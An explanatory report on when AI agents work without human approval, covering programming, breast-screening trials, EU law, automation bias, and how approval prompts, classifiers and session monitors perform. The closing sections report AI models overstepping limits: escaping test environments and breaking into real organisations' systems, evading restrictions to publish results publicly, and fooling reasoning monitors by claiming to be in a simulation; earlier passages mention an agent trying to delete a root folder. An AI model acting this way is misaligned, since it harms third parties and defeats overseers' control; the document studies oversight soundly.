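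As in other fields, it is hard to tell pressure from competitors apart from the wish to save money. Agents save enough labour in programming that many firms would probably have adopted them even if they had no competitors, although perhaps more slowly and with more review.

Competition can still reduce human control without anyone deciding to reduce it. The "double your output" target did not include review, and announcing it had little immediate effect on output. But as developers used AI more, the number of pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers. A manager who wanted a person to read every change would have had to hire more reviewers or accept a lower score on the company's measure of success.

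### What the older systems had

The order-splitting program, Auto GCAS and AutoNav each do one job. Their engineers could test them across the conditions the systems were likely to meet, and could tell fairly easily whether they had succeeded. For example, the fund can see what it paid for its shares, and it is clear whether the aircraft avoided the ground.

An AI agent often has none of these advantages. A user might ask the same agent to correct a program, answer a customer's complaint and book a restaurant, and no tester can try every request in advance. The model inside the agent also changes more often than an autopilot does. Teams told Pan and colleagues that a newer model could break an agent that had worked well, so some ran an old model alongside the new one. For many requests, reasonable people would also disagree about what a good result is.

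Firms that use agents successfully often supply the missing features themselves. One team in the study built an agent that helps doctors get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can complete each step alone but can't change the order or the goal. Other teams let their agents read data but not change it, or made them work in a copy of the system until their output passed checks.

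These measures narrow the task, but they don't quickly show whether the agent has succeeded. The insurance team learns about some mistakes only when the money fails to arrive or a patient's treatment is delayed. By then, the agent may have repeated the same mistake in hundreds of other cases. This is a good reason to keep a person checking each case, even though the agent could work much faster without one.

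### Why programming came first

Programmers had easy ways to check code before AI agents arrived. A compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code within seconds. A test suite runs the program on examples with known answers, and Bun's contained more than a million checks. Because Bun's tests were written in a different language from Bun, they could check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the Zig one.

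Translations from one programming language to another benefit most, because the old program defines the right answer. The developer who worked on Ladybird required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou describes translating a company's command-line tool into a language he could barely read. He moved one command at a time, in more than 40 pull requests, and kept the old behaviour and tests as the standard. A new feature has no old version to compare with, and its tests cover only the problems someone thought of.

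Mistakes in code are also easy to undo. Programmers keep a record of every commit and can return to an earlier version if a change turns out badly. An agent can make hundreds of changes in a separate copy before any of them reaches a user. This protection can fail, as Sumner found when agents used the version-control system itself to discard one another's work. It also can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again.

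It also helped that programmers had been reviewing one another's pull requests long before AI wrote any, so agents could join a process in which nobody's work went straight to customers. Programmers built the agents and naturally began with their own work. Language models also became useful in programming early because there was a lot of published code to train them on.

Agents are now spreading to other work, partly through the same tools. In Anthropic's data, data analysis and writing ordinary documents together grew from about 10% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. Anthropic regards it as an open question whether law, medicine and finance will follow the same path as programming, because checking an agent's work in those fields can take a lot of effort. Lawyers, for example, can't test a contract by running it, as programmers can with code.

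### The reasons compared

| Reason for autonomy | Field where it was important | Strength for AI agents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | High-speed share trading | Weak, except in live conversations and a few similar jobs | Two-thirds of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond |
| Distance | Spacecraft | Weak | Agents often work overnight, but someone can usually answer a question if necessary |
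| Labour cost | Order-splitting programs and the two-pilot cockpit | Strong | 72% of builders wanted to save hours of human work; one engineer with agents translated Bun in 11 days |
| Scale | Electronic trading | Strong in programming, less clear elsewhere | Agents made 6,502 commits to Bun, too many for one person to approve in the time |
| Fewer human errors | Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft | Unproven for most tasks | Models do well on checkable tasks, but few firms compare agents with people on whole jobs |
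| Competition | High-speed share trading | Probably strong, but hard to separate from labour cost | Employers set targets for AI use, and human review fell at a company that doubled its output |

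## Which tasks keep a person in charge?

Programmers can let agents work alone because tests catch many mistakes and version control can undo them. In other work, a person often stays in charge even when the software performs very well. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found a larger share of the cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and did 44% less image reading. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images and decided whether to call her back for more tests.

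There are six common reasons to keep a person in charge. Checking the result may take too long or cost too much. A mistake may cause irreversible harm. The situation may be unlike anything the engineers tested, or the goal may be so unclear that choosing it is most of the job. The law may require a person to answer for the outcome, and the people affected may simply want a person. Several of these reasons apply to breast screening.

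### How the Swedish trial divided the work

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray examination of the breast, because the second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to do this easily. The trial randomly assigned women to the standard method or to one that used AI software called Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported method worked:

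1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.
3. The radiologist, who could see the score, read the images. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman, or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions were to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

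The software therefore had full autonomy only over whether a second radiologist would look at the images. It shared the search for suspicious areas with the radiologist and could influence, but not make, the decision to recall the patient.

Radiologists did 61,248 readings and found 338 cancers in the AI-supported screening group, compared with 109,692 readings and 262 cancers in the standard screening group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which also count interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. With these included, AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of the cancers and standard screening 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.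 There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its main purpose.

The radiologists' decisions mattered most for the examinations the software scored highest. Among the first 80,000 women, the software put 490 examinations in its top category. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women and raised the group's total recalls by 35%. Most of the 301 would probably have had further tests that found no cancer.

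The case for a radiologist is much weaker for examinations with low scores. Radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. Lång and colleagues still see a reason to keep the radiologist, because a radiologist's final decision satisfies established medical and legal requirements, whereas the legal and ethical position of software that reads alone is uncertain.

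### Mistakes that stay hidden or can't be undone

A missed cancer may not be found for two years. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the figures on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A screening service that removed its radiologists and then installed a worse version of the software could harm many women before anyone noticed.

Some work is never clearly shown to be right or wrong. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents. One, who worked on a legal and regulatory compliance agent, said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct". Another had an agent so specialised that the team could test it only on the client's own examples, and the client could not supply enough. Fourteen of the developers had added checks on their agents' actions, often by having another AI model do the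 checking. But 17 of the 35 worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, partly because many of these also relied on AI. Where checks are too expensive or unreliable, the cautious choice is to keep an expert in charge.

Deleting data, for example, may do harm that is impossible to undo. One of the IBM agents asks its user to confirm before it deletes a policy. In another team, security staff found an agent trying to delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Some developers try to make every action reversible instead, but two said that this isn't always possible.

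Approving only the irreversible actions can take little time. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need four approvals. At 30 seconds each, those would take two minutes, while approving all 500 actions would take more than four hours. But it is hard to know in advance which four actions need approval. A command to delete old files can look routine even when one of them is the only copy.

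### Untested situations and unclear goals

Hospitals have used software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an independent study of one such system already in use. The study measured the chance that the software would give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. That chance was only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect software. The hospital had not detected the problem in routine use.

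The Swedish results might not hold elsewhere either. Radiologists read all the images at a single centre, the X-ray machines came from one manufacturer, and most of the readers were very experienced. One of the IBM developers similarly said that agents in a live environment face unexpected events that controlled tests don't capture. Airlines keep two pilots partly to handle such events.

Even thorough testing can't settle what a system should aim for. In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, software labelled low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and radiologists read the rest twice with its help. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. For every 1,000 women, seven more were recalled and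 one more cancer was found, so six more women had a false alarm.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much an early diagnosis is worth compared with six women's anxiety and extra tests. Reasonable people could disagree about that, even with more accurate measurements. But a health service could make this choice once, by setting the score above which it recalls women, and let the software apply it. People would then control the policy without reading every image.

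In other jobs, the goal becomes clear only as the work proceeds. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved. For design and planning, the typical developer would accept suggestions from AI but wanted to do the work and make the decisions themselves. One warned that a misunderstanding at this stage "can derail entire projects". Someone who plans a program has to find out what its users need, notice where their requests conflict, and decide which requests to turn down. An AI that did all this alone would choose the goal as well as pursue it.

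### What the law demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. It does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed its original start date of August 2026. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 will apply from 2028 to other high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws.

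The article requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

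Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so an overseer who watches and can intervene may be enough. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, but the article doesn't specify how long a person should spend on a case or how many errors they should catch. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there can be exceptions for police and border authorities.

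Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that software makes about a person with no human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as when a bank's website automatically refuses a loan. The bank may still decide this way if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand that a person step in and can contest the decision. The software may therefore decide every case first, and a person may see only the cases in which somebody complains.

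Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated. European data protection authorities say that token involvement isn't enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't safely avoid the article by hiring a clerk who always follows the score, though the court didn't say how often the clerk would have to disagree with it.

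Licensing rules can demand more of the person. In California, a licensed civil engineer must prepare a civil engineering project's plans or be in "responsible charge" of them, and must sign and seal the final version. To meet the test for responsible charge in the state's regulations, the engineer must be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions in the plans, and show enough knowledge of the project to have made them.

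These rules don't forbid the engineer from using AI or specify which calculations to repeat by hand. But an engineer who couldn't explain why the software chose a particular beam would probably fail the test, even if the beam was strong enough. The engineer has to understand the work well enough to defend it, while Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to intervene.

### What workers and developers want

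Many workers would give some of their work to AI. Shao, Zope and colleagues (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks from their own occupations. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task completely, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, and the most common reason for wanting AI to do a task was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the average was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation."

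On 47.5% of the tasks in the study, workers wanted more human involvement than 52 AI experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership between person and AI.

About 28% of the workers expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI in their work. Among them, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. Better AI should reduce the doubts about accuracy but would probably increase the fear of losing jobs.

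In 74% of their 1,535 responses about particular tasks, the developers at Microsoft would not let AI go ahead without their approval, and in many of these they wanted only suggestions or no AI at all. They would accept full automation in 16%. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One said that approving a code review "puts my name on it". Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to let AI make the decisions. AI models sorted the written answers into levels of autonomy, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the results.

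Many of these developers also wanted people to do the mentoring, because they valued the relationship. But a person who needs help may feel differently. One developer liked asking AI questions that would have been embarrassing to ask a more knowledgeable colleague. Both surveys were about respondents' own work, so they provide little evidence of what patients, customers or loan applicants want.

Individual attitudes may matter more than the type of task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) compared 11 activities in software development and found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. 12% of developers supervised the agent closely even for testing, while 13% let it work independently on planning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which includes a survey of 115 software practitioners, suggests one explanation: people can't fully predict what an agent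 will do, so they grant permission using rules of thumb, such as how familiar or risky the task seems.

Developers who build agents for others have to weigh safety against usefulness. The IBM developers prioritized risks to the agent's performance, adoption or legal compliance. Twenty-two of the 35 said safety measures increased engineering costs, and 12 described a conflict between safety and performance. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one said.

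They often reduced risk by restricting the agent instead of adding a person. Fifteen limited their agents to preset actions or forms of response, while seven had users confirm or revise what the agent did. One replaced an adaptable agent with a fixed sequence of steps. These numbers come from interviews at a single company and may not be typical, but they suggest that firms can make an agent less autonomous without putting anyone in charge of its individual decisions.

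### Are these barriers temporary?

Some software already works without an expert's approval. Sánchez describes a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist rereading the images. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, it met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration, correctly identifying 87.2% of patients with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. In the studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, AI could also handle an average of 42% of chest X-rays without a radiologist, and it detected 97.8% of the abnormal ones.

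Expert opinion about what AI can't do also goes out of date quickly. In early 2025, the experts in Shao and colleagues' study thought that only two of the 104 occupations, mathematics and aerospace engineering, would need continuous human involvement for most of their work. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics.

The six reasons would not all disappear in the same way, however.

| What would have to change | Reason for keeping a person | Example |
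|---|---|---|
| Systems improve and prove themselves in more places | Untested situations | The sepsis software |
| Checking gets cheaper | Results that are hard to check | Legal compliance advice |
| Checking gets cheaper | Harm that can't be undone | Deleting the only copy of a file |
| People make a different choice about responsibility | Unclear or disputed goals | How many false alarms to accept for each cancer found |
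| People make a different choice about responsibility | Legal duties | The engineer's seal |
| People make a different choice about responsibility | A wish for a person | Mentoring |

As systems improve, there should gradually be fewer situations they can't handle. A hospital can also test software on its own patients before relying on it. But developers keep releasing new versions, and the hospital may need to test each one.

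**Cheaper checking** matters because better software doesn't automatically make it easier to show that the software is safe. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that serious mistakes happen in fewer than a fraction p of cases. If it finds no mistakes at all, it needs to check about

3 ÷ p cases.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100, the hospital has to check 300 cases, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases and 2,500 hours. The hospital may well need the stricter standard when a single mistake can't be undone. Proving that software has become 100 times as safe therefore takes 100 times as much work, unless checking becomes faster. Simulation speeds up checking in some fields, as with JPL's virtual rover, but nobody can yet simulate a patient's next two years well enough to find out whether a clear mammogram was right.

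How much responsibility software is given depends on more than how good it is. The Swedish and Spanish trials both used Transpara 1.7, but the researchers chose to test different things. In Sweden a radiologist read every examination, while the Spanish method let the software clear low-risk women alone. The Spanish trial didn't fully hand over responsibility, because radiologists also read all the mammograms in the standard way for comparison. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the Spanish researchers still see legal and ethical questions about letting AI read first.

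A legislature could answer the legal questions by making the manufacturer or the screening service liable for cancers that the software misses. It could also entitle every woman to have a doctor look at her images, however accurate the software becomes. Better software doesn't make either choice wrong, but it can make the second a poorer use of radiologists' time, because a service that is short of them could assign them to patients who are more likely to be ill.

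## Does human oversight still work when software does most of the work?

Keeping a person in charge makes software safer only if that person can catch its mistakes. People are bad at this when they have to watch software that is nearly always right, or approve hundreds of its actions one at a time. Developers of AI agents have therefore begun to replace step-by-step approval with plans that users review in advance, automatic checks, and monitors that can halt the work. Early results favour these methods, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the agents.

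### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem long before anyone built an AI agent. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work and a person took over when something went wrong. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which tends to include the hardest cases.
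2. The operator no longer practises on the easy parts. Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves.
3. In an emergency, the operator also has to work out what is going on. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly can't do that.
4. Between emergencies, the operator has to watch for rare faults. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.
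5. An attentive operator still can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because firms installed the computer to decide faster and take more into account than a person could.

More reliable software makes these problems worse. A supervisor who has to step in every week gets about 50 problems a year to learn from, but one who has to step in once every five years may never have handled one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that the systems of her day relied on supervisors who had once done the job by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

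Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own. Her argument is also strongest for urgent work, since she thought people could be "impressive problem solvers" when they weren't under time pressure. Few AI agents do work so urgent that a person has no time to think.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official investigation, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), traced the crash to a series of events, summarised in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand.

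One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The crash therefore fits most of Bainbridge's argument. The automation handled the easy part of the flight and stopped at a difficult moment, so the pilots had to do something they had hardly practised while they worked out what was wrong. One accident can't show whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall.

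### Over-reliance and lost skill

People also tend to accept a computer's advice when they should reject it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, but still dropped from 82% to 46%.

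This is compatible with the Swedish trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI. If the advice is usually right, people who follow it too readily can still do better on average than they would alone, but they provide less protection when it is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that doctors lose skill as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

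### Are people and AI better together?

Ideally, a supervisor with the final say keeps the AI's good answers and corrects its bad ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether this happens. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

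People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

Three tasks from one of the studies used the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy. Two of them came out in opposite ways:

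| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected, but for every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI improved results when people were better at the task (g = 0.46) and worsened them when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Giving a person the final say may therefore lower average accuracy once the AI is better than the person.

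Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern also holds for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some figures may be wrong.

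In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This result is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Practice with feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Experiments that gave this feedback had somewhat better joint results, though the researchers call this finding tentative.

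Supervisors are also there to prevent rare disasters, not just to improve average accuracy. Suppose a reviewer adds four errors per 100 cases, and each error costs $100. Over 10,000 cases the added errors cost $40,000, but the reviewer is still worth having if they prevent one $1 million disaster. Average accuracy doesn't show whether reviewers catch such disasters, and Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that they do.

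### Oversight on paper

Many laws nevertheless assume that people can supervise software effectively. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do what these policies require.

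He adds that the policies can do harm, because an agency may adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm on the assumption that a person will correct it, then blame that person when it goes wrong. Green doesn't want to leave the decisions to software instead. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why it needs it, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval. By that standard, the EU's oversight duties described earlier are incomplete, because making overseers aware that they may rely on a system too much doesn't show that they can avoid it.

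*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how blame reaches the supervisor. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and those who built or ran it.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse. The press blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the designers had left out the indicator.

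Air France 447 is another of her examples. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they weren't the only people who could have prevented the crash. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew the speed probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied the icing problem and decided not to make the change mandatory.

A third case is less clear. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so she had some control and failed to use it. But Uber had also assigned one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, for much longer than the half-hour Bainbridge thought anyone could stay attentive.

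### Why approving every action fails

Approving an agent's actions keeps people busier than watching a dial, but they soon stop reading the requests, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of the requests. The company later reported 97%.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The better test is whether people refuse the dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.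 The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, an AI program that judges whether an action is safe to run. It blocked 89% of them. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
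| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers with their own data at risk would probably be more careful. Anthropic also built the classifier and ran the study. Commands that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them are harder to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent exceeding what its user had authorised, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic said the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

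### What developers use instead

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit its own project without a check, because version control can undo the edits. The classifier checks riskier actions. It sees the user's requests and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

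Users can also approve a plan before the agent starts, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. This suggests they think harder about plans, although plans may also be wrong more often than single actions.

Some oversight depends on the agent asking for help. Anthropic trains its models to pause and ask when a request is ambiguous. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. But an agent won't ask if it doesn't recognise that it needs help.

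Other checks cover the whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Told to post some results only to the company's internal chat, it got around restrictions and published them on a public website. After this and other failures, OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, built tests from them, added a monitor that reviews the whole session, and then restored limited access. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

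In 1983, Bainbridge similarly recommended automatic alarms for rare faults and automatic shutdown wherever stopping was simple and cheap. Pausing a programming agent is much easier than stopping an aircraft in flight. The alarm still has to reach someone who will act on it, which didn't happen with the 97 emails that staff at Knight Capital overlooked.

### What would show that these methods work?

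The best evidence would come from a trial on real projects. A firm could randomly assign similar work to step-by-step approval or to plan approval with monitoring, then count the serious mistakes. The trial would have to be large because such mistakes are rare. If they occurred in one session in 1,000 under step-by-step approval and one in 2,000 under plan approval, the firm would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

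No company seems to have published a trial like this. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users mostly chose the method themselves, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions.

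Companies also replay past failures to see whether new monitors would catch them. This is useful, but it tests the monitors only on problems the company already knows about. Neither method shows whether people who now rarely intervene will still be able to in a few years. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments in the 2026 *AutoAnalysis* don't settle that either.

### How the failures of 2026 changed the rules

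On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions reports of AI misbehaviour from Google.

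In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and added a fourth case. The tests were hacking exercises, and the instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. The fourth case dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Anthropic first put most of the blame on the faulty setup. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they dismissed evidence that their targets were real and pursued the exercise recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. One model stopped when it recognised that it was attacking a real system, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

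The incidents also exposed a weakness in using AI to supervise AI. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI tightened its rules in stages, and by August it had paused some training and expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff should now pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

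In September another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed it on 1 October without live internet access, so the models now practise on stored copies of web pages.

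OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company accepts that its stricter requirements slow releases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes including stricter conditions for outside firms that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

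Companies didn't reduce autonomy everywhere. About two weeks after disclosing its first three incidents, Anthropic stopped requiring approval for each action by default in its programming agent. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the models in the tests had run without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI says it won't restore live internet access in its most advanced training until better safeguards justify it, but according to Engadget it hasn't said what those improvements would be.
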